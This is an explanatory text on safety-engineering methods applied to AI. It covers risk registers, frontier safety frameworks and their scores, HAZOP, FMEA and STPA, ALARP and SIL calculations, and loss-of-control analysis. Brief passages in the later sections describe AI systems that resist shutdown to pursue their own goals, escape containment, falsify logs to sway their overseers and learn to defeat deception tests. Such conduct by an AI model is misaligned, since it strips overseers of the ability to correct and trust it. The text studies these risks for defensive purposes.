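| Scope | Second release of the model, about 200,000 controller programs a year |
| Owner | Head of the coding product, who can switch off controller programming |
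| Tolerance | 0.1 serious injuries a year, or one in ten years |
| Risk before treatment | 4 serious injuries a year |
| Key risk indicator | Share of test programs that bypass an interlock: 0.4% (20 of 5,000) |
| Control | A separate checker blocks code that bypasses an interlock; it stopped 98.5% of faulty programs in tests |
| Threshold and action | If the indicator exceeds 0.5% or the checker stops less than 98%, the owner switches off controller programming |
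| Residual risk | 0.06 serious injuries a year, or about one in 17 years |
| Assumptions | Customers' own tests find nine in ten faulty programs; one in 20 of the rest injures someone |
| Next step | The owner collects customers' reports of faulty programs by March, to replace the assumptions |
| Review | The product team repeats both tests after every update, and the risk specialists repeat them every quarter |

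An indicator of 0.4% means 800 faulty programs a year. Customers miss 80 of them, and one in 20 of those injures someone, causing four injuries a year. With the checker, only 12 faulty programs reach customers, and the same calculation gives 0.06 injuries a year.

The two assumptions matter as much as the measurements. If customers found only half of the faulty programs, the residual risk would be 0.3 injuries a year, three times the tolerance. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that a register document its scope and assumptions, how staff identified each risk, and what changed between versions. If this entry left out its assumptions, readers would have no reason to doubt its precise estimate.

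### Why harm to people needs a different standard

ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, meaning the organisation's objectives. The definition covers opportunities as well as losses. Staff who follow it could rate the interlock problem by the compensation the company might have to pay, and treat it by buying insurance. The insurance would protect the company but not the machine operator.

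ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety in standards, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. Ziosi and colleagues take the order of the risk-management steps from ISO 31000 but prefer Guide 51 for what each step involves. They exclude treatments that leave the harm unchanged, such as transferring the risk to someone else.

Guide 51 also ranks protective measures, with inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. For the coding model, the first could be a model that cannot write controller programs at all, the second the checker, and the third a warning in the manual. The measures are ranked this way because a guard can break or be bypassed, and users may not read the warning.

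For these reasons, Guide 51 suits the interlock risk better than ISO 31000 does, and its definition of risk matches the one used in functional safety. Guide 51 is harder to apply to a general-purpose model because the analysis starts from the product's intended use and foreseeable misuse. A company still needs ISO 31000 for its legal and financial risks. It can record these in the same register as safety risks, but it shouldn't let expected profit offset an injury.

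### SaferAI's framework

Companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier AI, set out their risk policies in frontier safety frameworks. These typically name dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, and the safeguards the company will apply if a model acquires one of these capabilities. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), international standards have a more mature vocabulary and structure than these frameworks, but they are often abstract and their updates don't keep pace with frontier AI.

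Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) try to combine the two approaches in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, written at the non-profit SaferAI. The framework has four parts: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance.

The developer first identifies the risks known from published research. It may exclude one only if scientists agree that the risk is negligible or unlikely to apply, and it must document why. Red teams inside and outside the company then look for unforeseen risks without working from a fixed list. Campos and colleagues give the example of a model that can process very long texts, which might help with biological weapons by using material a user supplies, even if it learned nothing dangerous in training. The developer then describes, step by step, how each serious risk could lead to harm.

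In the second part, the developer sets a risk tolerance and translates it into pairs of measurements. A key risk indicator measures how dangerous the model might be, and a key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. In the framework's fictional example, the developer wants to keep the risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. The risk indicator is the model's score on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. If the model reaches 60%, the developer must achieve a specified level of security.

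The register entry works the same way. With a tolerance of 0.1 injuries a year and a risk indicator of 0.4%, the checker has to stop at least 97.5% of faulty programs. If the indicator doubled to 0.8%, the checker would have to stop 98.75%, and the existing one would no longer be good enough. Any two of the three values determine the third. A company that publishes only a capability threshold therefore hasn't told outsiders how much risk it accepts. Campos and colleagues want a developer that can't reach the required control level to stop development until it can.

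Linking a test score to harm is the difficult part. Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts which hacking tasks a model would have to master to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by ten percentage points. Passing a test built from those tasks would then indicate a specific increase in risk, although that estimate would depend on the experts' judgement. They acknowledge that current methods can't rigorously show that the control thresholds keep risk within tolerance. SaferAI has since built nine probabilistic models of AI-enabled cyber attacks, which Papadatos presents as a first attempt at a more quantitative approach.

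The third part, treatment, covers three kinds of measure:

- Containment measures control access to the model, mainly to prevent theft.
- Deployment measures, such as filters and identity checks on customers, limit misuse and accidents.
- Assurance processes provide positive evidence that a model with dangerous capabilities won't cause harm.

By early 2025, nobody had demonstrated an assurance process with strong guarantees for large language models, so the framework calls for developers to present credible plans for creating one.

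Governance, the fourth part, includes the three lines, board oversight, public disclosure and a culture in which staff can report problems without retaliation. The chief risk officer runs the process and challenges decisions but owns none of the risks. Campos and colleagues argue that without such a person, deadlines and performance targets are likely to take priority over safety.

They also want most of this work to happen before the final training run, the large computation that produces the model. Strong protection against theft takes a long time to build, and developers face less commercial pressure to compromise while the release is far away. Developers can use scaling laws, the observed relations between computing power and performance, to forecast which thresholds a model will cross. During and after training, they mainly have to measure the indicators, confirm that the safeguards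 work and continue the open-ended red-teaming.

The safety lifecycle follows the same order, with hazard analysis and safety requirements before realisation. But unlike the builders of the blade machine, AI developers can only forecast what their model will be able to do, so they need to be able to change the plan during training. They also need to start monitoring then, because a model that escapes control could cause harm before it is released.

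### How the companies' frameworks scored

In December 2025 SaferAI published an assessment based on these principles. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria cover the same four parts, each worth a quarter of the total. Scores range from 0% for a criterion that the framework doesn't mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher made the first assessment of three parts and another assessed governance. Two more then checked all the scores for consistency, and the team published its reasoning for each one.

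| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
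| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |

A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where such a company would score 75%. Risk officers, board committees and internal audit are long established in banking and aviation, so AI companies could adopt them now. Yet the median score for having an executive risk officer is 0%, and seven of the twelve companies score 0% on internal audit. In analysis and evaluation, copying the best commitments would score only 39%, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that suitable methods may not exist yet. No company expresses its risk tolerance as a combination of probability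 and severity.

The paper calls its criteria an "aspirational benchmark" and says that low scores may be natural in such a young field. It assesses what companies promise, not whether the promised processes are well designed or followed. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework had promised to share evaluation results. Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind in the paper, but AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also considers practices outside the frameworks, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

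SaferAI also wrote the framework behind the criteria and helped G42 write the policy that came third, as the authors disclose. For these reasons, the ranking is weak evidence of which company is safest, but the scores are better evidence of how little companies have committed to in writing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which Murray also contributed, says the frameworks' effectiveness is uncertain, they don't fully align with international risk-management standards, and no standardised outside audits exist.

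Some of the scores are already out of date. Anthropic's 34% is for the May 2025 version of its framework. In February 2026 the company removed its commitments to pause unilaterally, which would probably lower its score on halting development. Google DeepMind published its third framework in September 2025 and updated the announcement, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), in April 2026. AI45Lab, which maintains another Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, has followed its F1.0 report with F1.5, which evaluates more recent models.

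### Steps that lack agreed methods

Ziosi and colleagues reviewed each step of the risk-management process and sorted the open problems into three types: those where experts don't agree on a method, those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where companies apply an accepted method badly. Experts disagree on the method in five of the eleven problems under risk analysis, but in none of those under planning or evaluation. They caution that their list is only illustrative, and that a step may have few listed problems because it is poorly understood.

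Planning has problems of the other two types. Established industries define acceptable risk by likelihood and severity, while AI companies mostly use capability thresholds. Many also measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a baseline, which may be a competitor's model. If two companies take turns releasing models and each allows 10% more risk than the other's last model, the risk more than doubles after eight releases, although each step looks small. The version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues scored allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor developed the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards.

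Staff can consult databases of past AI incidents when they identify risks. These databases depend largely on voluntary reports, so they contain the cases that attracted attention, which may not be the most likely or most severe. Many safeguards are also too new for anyone to know how often they fail in use.

Analysis has the most serious gaps. Capability tests measure what a model can do, which is only one part of the risk. Small changes in how testers phrase a request can also alter the results, so the 0.4% in the register entry might change with another set of requests. There is also no settled way to combine test results with usage data and incident reports. The assumption that one in 20 undetected faults injures someone might have to come from expert judgement, and Ziosi and colleagues note that how to use such judgement properly for frontier AI remains underexplored.

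At the evaluation step, companies usually judge each risk separately. They have no agreed criteria for judging a model with several risks that are each barely acceptable, especially if one concerns injuries, another financial losses and a third discrimination.

Risk treatment is uncertain because many safeguards don't withstand deliberate attacks. For example, developers can suppress dangerous knowledge in a model, but attackers can often bring it back. One public competition collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on recent models from seven companies. A checker that stops 98.5% of faulty programs in ordinary tests may stop far fewer when a user is trying to get around it.

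### How the process turns into paperwork

Suppose the next version of the coding model scores 0.8% on the risk indicator two weeks before its launch. With the existing checker, the estimated risk is 0.12 injuries a year, which exceeds the tolerance. The owner should switch off controller programming or delay the release. But someone could instead assume that customers' tests find 19 in 20 faulty programs, rather than nine in ten, and raise the threshold to match. That would lower the estimate to 0.06 and make the entry look acceptable again without making the model any safer.

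Campos and colleagues warn that without regular independent checks, risk management can quickly become "purely performative". They also describe how bad news gets lost when managers at every level have an incentive to report good results. Senior executives then see only a small part of what they need to know, even if nobody lies to them.

Changes between versions of a published framework can reveal the same decline. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments between February and August 2025 and dropped its promise to have safeguards tested externally. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold partly by a doubling of the pace of AI research compared with 2020 to 2024. The next version of its framework refers only to "historical rates" and replaces the names of three review councils with "appropriate governance function".

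Such changes may reflect experience, and a company's internal rules may be stricter than its public ones. Outsiders can't tell unless the company explains its reasons, as Anthropic did at length when it removed its pause commitments. The timing of a change can also be informative. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those for cyber capabilities. The final framework, published in August, no longer included them. The timing doesn't prove why xAI removed them, but an auditor should ask why a company removed a threshold after its model exceeded it.

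California's SB 53 may also encourage vague wording. It allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, so every precise commitment creates a legal risk.

An audit helps only if it checks the right things. Anthropic's policy provided for an outside review about once a year, covering "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a review could pass the altered register entry, because every field is complete and the owner has signed it.

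Warning signs include a risk owner who has no power to delay a release and a residual risk that stays the same from one model to the next. Auditors can compare the dates when thresholds and assumptions changed with the dates of the test results. They can also ask each risk owner when an entry in the risk register last changed a decision. If no owner can name a case, the register probably just records decisions that managers had already made.

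## Finding the hazards and deciding how much risk must be removed

A risk register can list only the hazards that someone has found, so engineers use structured methods to search for them. Three of the most widely used are HAZOP, FMEA and STPA. A driverless warehouse vehicle shows how each works.

The vehicle carries pallets along a marked route. People work in the same building but are supposed to stay off the route. A neural network trained on images of people detects anyone on the route from camera images and signals a controller, which applies the brakes. The hazard is the vehicle moving towards a person, and the safety function is to detect the person and stop the vehicle in time.

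### HAZOP: deviations from the design

The British chemical company ICI developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) in the early 1970s. A team from several disciplines goes through a design item by item and combines each of its parameters with guide words such as "no", "more" and "less". *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* gives the example of too much flow in a valve, where the valve is the item, "too much" the guide words and flow the parameter. The team then works out the possible causes and consequences of each deviation.

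On the warehouse vehicle, the item could be the neural network and the parameter its reports of people:

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No report of a person on the route | The person is crouching behind a box | The vehicle doesn't brake |
| Late | The report comes too late to stop | The person steps out from behind a rack | The vehicle brakes but still hits the person |
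| Less | A report of one person when there are two | They are standing close together | The vehicle moves off when one of them leaves |
| More | Reports of people who aren't there | Coats on hooks, reflections | The vehicle keeps stopping until staff switch the function off |

The last row is easy to overlook, because a false alarm seems harmless until someone gets tired of it.

HAZOP's guide words came from chemical plants, and *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) notes that the HAZOP standard has none for the tasks of an automated vehicle. Engineers have to adapt them, and according to *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016), there is no systematic way to do this. The number of deviations also grows quickly, and the result depends heavily on who is on the team. This dependence is a serious weakness when the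 system has a learned component. "No report" prompts the team to consider when the network might miss someone, but they may think of people crouching and not of the hooded suits that people wear in the cold store.

### FMEA: one failure at a time

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) began in the US military, according to *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025). Engineers list the parts of a system, then record how each part can fail, what the effect would be and how anyone would notice. They can also apply the method to the steps of a process, such as training a neural network.

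| Part | Failure | Effect | How anyone would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | The pads wear down | The vehicle needs more distance to stop | Monthly brake test |
| Camera | Dirt covers the lens | The network misses more people | Automatic check of image sharpness |
| Network | It misses a person in many images in a row | The vehicle doesn't brake | Possibly only after a near miss |

A network that misses a person in one image usually processes another image a fraction of a second later. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes an automated car approaching a stopped car. The automated car's tracking software loses the stopped car after nine missed detections in a row, and five more lead to a crash. The failure that needs analysing is therefore 14 misses in a row.

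If the network missed one image in ten and the misses were independent, the chance of 14 in a row would be 1 in 100 trillion. But consecutive images are almost identical, so whatever caused the first miss will probably cause the next 13. Multiplying the probabilities would therefore understate the risk.

The manufacturer can supply wear data for the brake pads but has no comparable data for the neural network. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) rates the likelihood that an unfamiliar object will make a car's perception system fail as "medium", because such objects are rare. How rare they are depends on where the car drives, so the rating may not apply in another city.

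FMEA also tends to miss accidents in which no part fails. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure, which a language model presents as current and a technician then follows. They extend FMEA to cover such interactions and those between AI agents, as well as an agent's memory and permissions.

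### STPA: unsafe commands

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from those interactions. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue that older methods treat accidents as chains of failures or deviations, an approach that suited electromechanical equipment better than software. One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander, whose legs were known to send false signals as they unfolded. The software requirements didn't mention this, so the software treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface, although every part had met its requirements.

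STPA has four steps. Analysts first define the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the warehouse vehicle, the loss is an injury and the hazard is movement towards a person. They then draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands and what feedback they receive. The vehicle's controller commands the brakes and receives the network's reports. Above it, a warehouse manager sets the speed limit and receives reports of stops and near misses.

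In the third step, the analysts consider how each command could be unsafe. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, uses four column headings for this, and the brake command has an entry under each:

- **Not provided:** a person is on the route and the controller doesn't brake.
- **Provided:** the controller brakes so hard that a tall load topples onto someone.
- **Too early, too late or out of order:** the controller brakes when the vehicle can no longer stop in time.
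- **Stopped too soon or applied too long:** the controller releases the brakes while the person is still there.

The fourth step is to explain how each unsafe command could occur. Suppose a worker drops a box on the route and the vehicle stops correctly. The worker kneels to pick up the box and disappears below the camera's field of view. The network correctly reports no visible person, and the controller releases the brakes, as programmed. Preventing this accident takes a new requirement rather than a better network: after stopping for a person, the vehicle must stay still until someone confirms that the route is clear. The same step applies to the manager, who might raise the speed limit to clear a backlog without checking whether the vehicle can still stop in time.

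*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) reports that many regard STPA as finding everything the older methods find and more. But STPA takes a lot of work, and *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) notes that developers of machine-learning software often lack the expertise. FMEA is still the better choice for the brakes, because it identifies the failures whose rates engineers will later need. STPA is better for the connections between the network, the controller and the staff. The team can learn which people the network will fail to recognise only from data and tests, not from STPA, FMEA or HAZOP.

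### How much risk is tolerable

Once engineers know the hazards, they need to decide how far to reduce each risk. Tolerable risk is the level of risk a society accepts in return for some benefit. A company's own risk appetite can be stricter than this level but can't replace it.

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* sets out the British approach, which divides risks into three regions. A risk in the unacceptable region rules out an activity whatever its benefits, except in exceptional circumstances. A broadly acceptable risk is so small that the regulator doesn't usually ask for further action. Tolerable risks fall between these two regions, and people accept them provided they are properly assessed, kept as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) and reviewed periodically.

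A risk to a worker is unacceptable above a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year. For members of the public who have the risk imposed on them, the limit is 1 in 10,000. A risk below 1 in a million per year is broadly acceptable for both groups. The upper limits are generous. According to the consultancy Risktec, a 1 in 1,000 risk is equivalent to 116 hang-gliding flights or 200 scuba dives in a year, and companies often design new facilities to a stricter limit of between 1 and 3 in 10,000. HSE says that the limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, the death rate in construction was about 1 in 21,000.

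Large accidents have a separate limit. HSE proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if it is estimated to happen more than once in 5,000 years. It derived this figure from the risk that ministers had judged just tolerable around the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. HSE describes all its figures as guidelines, and public concern can outweigh them. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain introduced licences for adventure activities even though the historical risk of death was low.

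A company that stays within the risk limits must still make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). It must take a further precaution unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Bampton (2025) explains that a company therefore cannot choose a significantly cheaper option that protects people less, although a measure required for a new plant may not be reasonably practicable in an old one.

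Suppose the vehicle would kill 0.005 people a year without its braking function and 0.00001 with it. Over ten years, the function would prevent about 0.05 deaths. If preventing one death is worth £2 million (an illustrative figure), the benefit is about £100,000, so the company couldn't refuse to spend £20,000 on the function. A second sensor that cut the remaining risk by 90% would prevent another 0.00009 deaths over ten years, a benefit of £180. If the sensor cost £3,000, the company would have a good argument for leaving it out.

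That argument would fail if such sensors were already established good practice, because HSE expects companies to follow good practice whatever their risk estimates. HSE also acknowledges that good practice may not exist for new hazards. A company that relies on a learned component can't simply copy what others do, so its decision depends more on its own risk estimates than it would with an ordinary machine guard.

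### From a tolerable risk to a SIL

*Applying the Latest Standard for Functional Safety* (Foord, Gulland and colleagues, 2004) describes how engineers get from a tolerable risk to a safety integrity level. They estimate the risk without the safety function, set the tolerable risk and calculate the reduction needed. They then subtract the reduction that other protection already provides, and the safety function has to provide the rest.

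The figures for the warehouse vehicle are fictional but typical of the inputs:

1. A person enters the vehicle's path once a year.
2. The person fails to step clear one time in 10.
3. Contact kills one time in 20.

Without the braking function, the expected number of deaths is 1 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 a year, or one every 200 years. The company sets a target of 0.00001 deaths a year, so the function may fail at most 0.00001 ÷ 0.005 = 0.002 of the times it is needed, or one in 500. A PFD of 0.002 falls in the SIL 2 band.

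A target of 1 in 100,000 is realistic. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* puts a British worker's annual risk of a fatal accident at work just below that figure. But whoever sets the target has to specify whose risk it limits. If 50 workers are equally likely to enter a vehicle's path, each bears a risk of 1 in 5 million, whereas a cleaner who is the only person to enter it bears the whole risk. A warehouse with 20 such vehicles could expect 0.0002 deaths a year even though each vehicle meets its target.

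The level is also sensitive to the inputs:

| Change to the example | Deaths a year without the function | Required PFD | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005 | 0.002 | SIL 2 |
| People fail to step clear one time in 4 | 0.0125 | 0.0008 | SIL 3 |
| People fail to step clear one time in 5 and contact kills one time in 10 | 0.02 | 0.0005 | SIL 3 |
| The vehicle drives more slowly, so contact kills one time in 200 | 0.0005 | 0.02 | SIL 1 |
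| A gate reduces entries to one in 10 years | 0.0005 | 0.02 | SIL 1 |
| The target is 0.000001 deaths a year | 0.005 | 0.0002 | SIL 3 |

Any change that more than doubles the estimated deaths raises the requirement to SIL 3, and few warehouse operators could say whether people fail to step clear one time in 10 or one time in 4. In the table, a gate or a lower speed reduces the requirement to SIL 1, which suggests that either would be better than developing a SIL 3 network. Foord and colleagues likewise treat a SIL 3 result in the process industry as a reason to reconsider the design. On a typical offshore gas platform, 281 of 300 functions needed no SIL, 18 needed SIL 1 and one needed SIL 2.

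If people enter the path more than once a year, the function is rated on the scale for frequent demands instead. Suppose they cross it 250 times a year. The company can still tolerate only 0.002 dangerous failures a year, or about 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, which is again SIL 2. But the network may now miss only one person in 125,000 instead of one in 500, so the requirement on it is 250 times as strict at the same SIL.

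Frequent use is an advantage with hardware because, as Foord and colleagues point out, each demand also serves as a test. A brake that worked this morning will probably work at noon. This doesn't carry over to the network, because the fact that it detected a worker in a yellow vest is little evidence that it will detect a colleague in a cold-store suit.

Established industries also struggle with these inputs. In 2005 an overfilled petrol tank led to an explosion at Buncefield, an English fuel depot. Operators of similar sites later sent the regulator their layer of protection analyses, a common version of this calculation that gives credit for each independent safeguard. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined seven of them in detail. Most contained inappropriate or highly uncertain data. Only one tested how sensitive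 its result was to an input, and it tested just one input. One study did not make clear whether its target covered all the risks a worker faced on the site or just those from one tank. If experts make these mistakes with petrol tanks, nobody should accept a SIL for a learned component without seeing a table like the one above.

### The risk matrix

Many companies skip the calculation and use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. Colours show which combinations require action. A former ExxonMobil engineer explains the method in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, published in December 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns against building superintelligence. In the engineer's invented examples, the yearly chance that a valve scalds a worker is 1 in 10, and the chance that a toxic leak poisons an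 operator is 1 in 10,000. Oil and gas companies may tolerate an orange risk while they work to reduce it, but may have to shut down the plant for a red one.

A matrix lets a team sort hundreds of hazards in an afternoon, and everyone can see the result. But its categories are wide. If one row covers likelihoods from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the vehicle's likelihood of 0.005 shares a row with likelihoods five times smaller and nearly twice as large.

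Wide categories can even reverse the order of two risks. For example, two accidents could fall in that row of a matrix whose severity columns cover 1 to 9 deaths and 10 to 99. One would kill nine people and has a likelihood of 0.009 a year, which gives 0.081 expected deaths a year. The other would kill 11 people and has a likelihood of 0.0011 a year, which gives about 0.012. The matrix ranks the second accident higher, although the first would kill nearly seven times as many people on average.

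The matrix also treats each hazard separately. An analyst who divides the vehicle's route into ten aisles gets ten risks of 0.0005, each one row lower than before, without making the warehouse any safer. A matrix is therefore useful for deciding which hazards to study first but shouldn't determine how dependable a safety function has to be.

### Placing advanced AI on the matrix

An assessor can watch the route in the warehouse and count the people there, but the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know what equipment the model will control or who will be near it. Records of past incidents don't make up for this because, as Pan and colleagues note, they rarely include how much people used the system. Ten accidents could be many or few, depending on whether they happened in a thousand hours of use or a billion.

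The engineer nevertheless tries to place the worst credible outcome, human extinction, on the matrix. There is no historical data, so the engineer takes the likelihood from a 2023 survey of AI experts, whose median estimate was 5% or 10% depending on the question's wording. The engineer considers extinction much more likely than that. Both the likelihood and the severity are so high that the matrix needs extra rows and columns.

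During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Arthur Compton decided that he would leave if the chance of igniting the atmosphere exceeded 3 in a million. The survey's 5% is about 17,000 times as high. The engineer estimates very roughly that an international ban on superintelligence would reduce the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and a massive investment in alignment research by another factor of 10. Even in the best case, that leaves a risk of 1 in 20,000, about 17 times Compton's limit.

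The engineer acknowledges that the comparison is crude. The survey concerns the whole field and has no yearly rate, while a matrix normally shows the annual risk of one activity. The comparison also leaves out the benefits of AI. But even spread evenly over 50 years, a 5% risk is about 0.1% a year, which is five times HSE's limit for an accident that kills 50 people.

A stronger objection is that the survey measures opinion. AI experts have no theory comparable to the physics that let Compton's colleagues calculate whether the atmosphere would ignite. The placement shows that many knowledgeable people believe the risk is far above what other industries accept, but it isn't an estimate in the same sense as 0.005 deaths a year, and even that number was uncertain.

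### STPA for loss of control

STPA requires no probabilities, so several researchers have applied it to loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) compiled a table of possible causes for analysts to work through. They expect commands that come too late or last the wrong length of time to be especially difficult, because an AI system can act much faster than its human controllers. In one of their scenarios, which has no equivalent in the warehouse, the system has its own goals and obeys a shutdown command only when that doesn't interfere with them.

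*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analyses a fictional AI company whose coding agent can change the company's own software, with safeguards reconstructed from public documents. One hazard is that the safeguards no longer match the agent's abilities. A related unsafe command is a shutdown order that arrives after the agent has caused harm. Even with no broken component or malicious model, the order could come too late because the warning sat in a queue or because the staff member who saw it had to wait for approval.

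Two other methods revealed problems outside the model. A review of the published policies found that they give someone authority to expand the agent's use but give nobody authority to restrict it. A study of how ordinary work varies showed that a company could install a more capable model overnight while its monitoring remained tuned to the old one. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't confirmed that any of the hazards occur in practice, and that companies may handle these matters internally without saying so.

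They considered HAZOP and FMEA but used neither, because HAZOP assumes a process with a clear design intent and FMEA focuses on failures of individual components. They also chose not to rank the hazards, because a ranking based on public information would give "a false impression of quantitative grounding".

The shutdown order resembles an emergency stop, so a company could run drills to measure how often the order works in time. But the company couldn't calculate how reliable the order needs to be, because nobody knows how often an agent will do something dangerous or how much harm would follow. The vehicle's probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.002 came from those two quantities.

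STPA has other limits. Barrett and colleagues say that no method can guarantee a complete list of hazards, and that it's an open question whether theirs applies to superintelligence. *Engineering a safer world* notes that an AI system, unlike ordinary machinery, can act on the people and institutions meant to control it, for example by falsifying logs or influencing politics. Analysts therefore can't treat the upper levels of the control structure as fixed.

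### Capability thresholds

AI companies have mostly avoided both probabilities and systematic hazard analysis. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that all the frontier companies' safety frameworks relied on capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a company must add safeguards or stop. The frameworks that explained how companies identify hazards mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method.

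A comparable rule for warehouses would require SIL 2 braking on every vehicle heavier than a tonne. An inspector could enforce it by weighing vehicles, without estimating how often people enter the route. Capability thresholds have the same advantage, because a company can test a model before releasing it, when no accident data exist, and agree in advance how it will respond to each result.

The weight rule would apply equally to a route that someone enters once in 10 years and one that people cross every day. Capability thresholds have the same defect. If a model goes from one million users to ten million, its test scores stay the same, but the number of harmful attempts probably rises about tenfold. A threshold also covers only the dangers people thought of when they set it, which makes the lack of a systematic search more serious. Thresholds are a reasonable way to decide when a model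 needs closer study, but they can't replace a risk target.

### Whether to put numbers on these risks

Carlucci and colleagues give three reasons why nobody can yet calculate the risk of losing control. There is no agreed way to divide such an event into steps, no catastrophic case has ever occurred, and tests of whether a model would try to escape control are immature. Pan and colleagues do cite near misses from cyber evaluations, in which agents got past their containment or affected real systems while the usual safeguards were reduced or switched off. But nobody can calculate a rate from such cases without also counting the tests in which nothing happened.

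Measurements may also improve without the risk falling. The former ExxonMobil engineer distinguishes evident failures, which operators notice, from hidden ones, which appear only in an emergency. If developers train a model to pass tests for deception, it may learn to recognise and defeat them. The measured failure rate would then fall because evident failures had become hidden.

A company that releases a model has accepted some level of risk, whether or not it has written down a number. The engineer knows of no major AI company that has published an estimate of the risk that remains after its precautions, and thinks it is reasonable to insist on such an estimate. Outsiders can challenge a number and its assumptions, as the vehicle table illustrates, but they have little to challenge in a statement that the risk is "acceptable".

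Some risks are also easier to quantify than others. Carlucci and colleagues contrast loss of control with cyber attacks, for which analysts have a standard catalogue of attack steps and decades of data about attackers. Companies could estimate cyber risks now, and they could improve the estimates by recording how much people use their models as well as what goes wrong.

A rough range for the risk of loss of control can show that the risk is too high if even the lowest credible value exceeds the limit. Showing that the risk is low enough requires the highest credible value to be below the limit. The warehouse company can meet this condition by designing for the worst row in its table, a PFD of 0.0002. An AI company can't do the same while informed estimates of the worst outcome reach 10% or more. It can still publish its range and the reasons for it, but it shouldn't use a favourable figure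 from that range to justify a release.

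## Writing safety requirements for learned behaviour

The warehouse company's braking function is allowed to fail on at most one occasion in 500. Engineers can't build anything from that number alone, so they write a safety requirements specification, which sets out what a safety function must do, how fast, in which conditions and how dependably. According to IPESearch's *Endress Hauser safety system design*, HSE divided this document into functional requirements and safety integrity requirements when it sorted incidents by cause. The integrity requirements cover dependability, and the functional requirements cover the rest.

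For the warehouse vehicle, a short version could look like this, with fictional figures:

| Question | Requirement |
|---|---|
| What must the function do? | Stop the vehicle before it touches a person on the route, and keep it still until a worker confirms that the route is clear |
| How fast? | Start braking within 0.5 seconds of a person being 4 metres ahead |
| In which conditions? | Speed up to 2 metres a second, dry floor, normal lighting; people standing, kneeling or lying down, in any clothing the company issues |
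| How dependably? | Fail on at most one occasion in 500; the neural network may miss at most one person in 1,000 |

At 2 metres a second, the vehicle travels 1 metre before it starts to brake. If it then slows by 1 metre per second every second, it needs another 2 metres to stop, which leaves 1 metre to spare. But the vehicle will hit someone who steps out from behind a rack 2 metres ahead, even if the network works perfectly. Barriers at the ends of the racks have to prevent this, and the specification should mention them so that nobody removes them to save space.

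### Why mistakes at this step matter most

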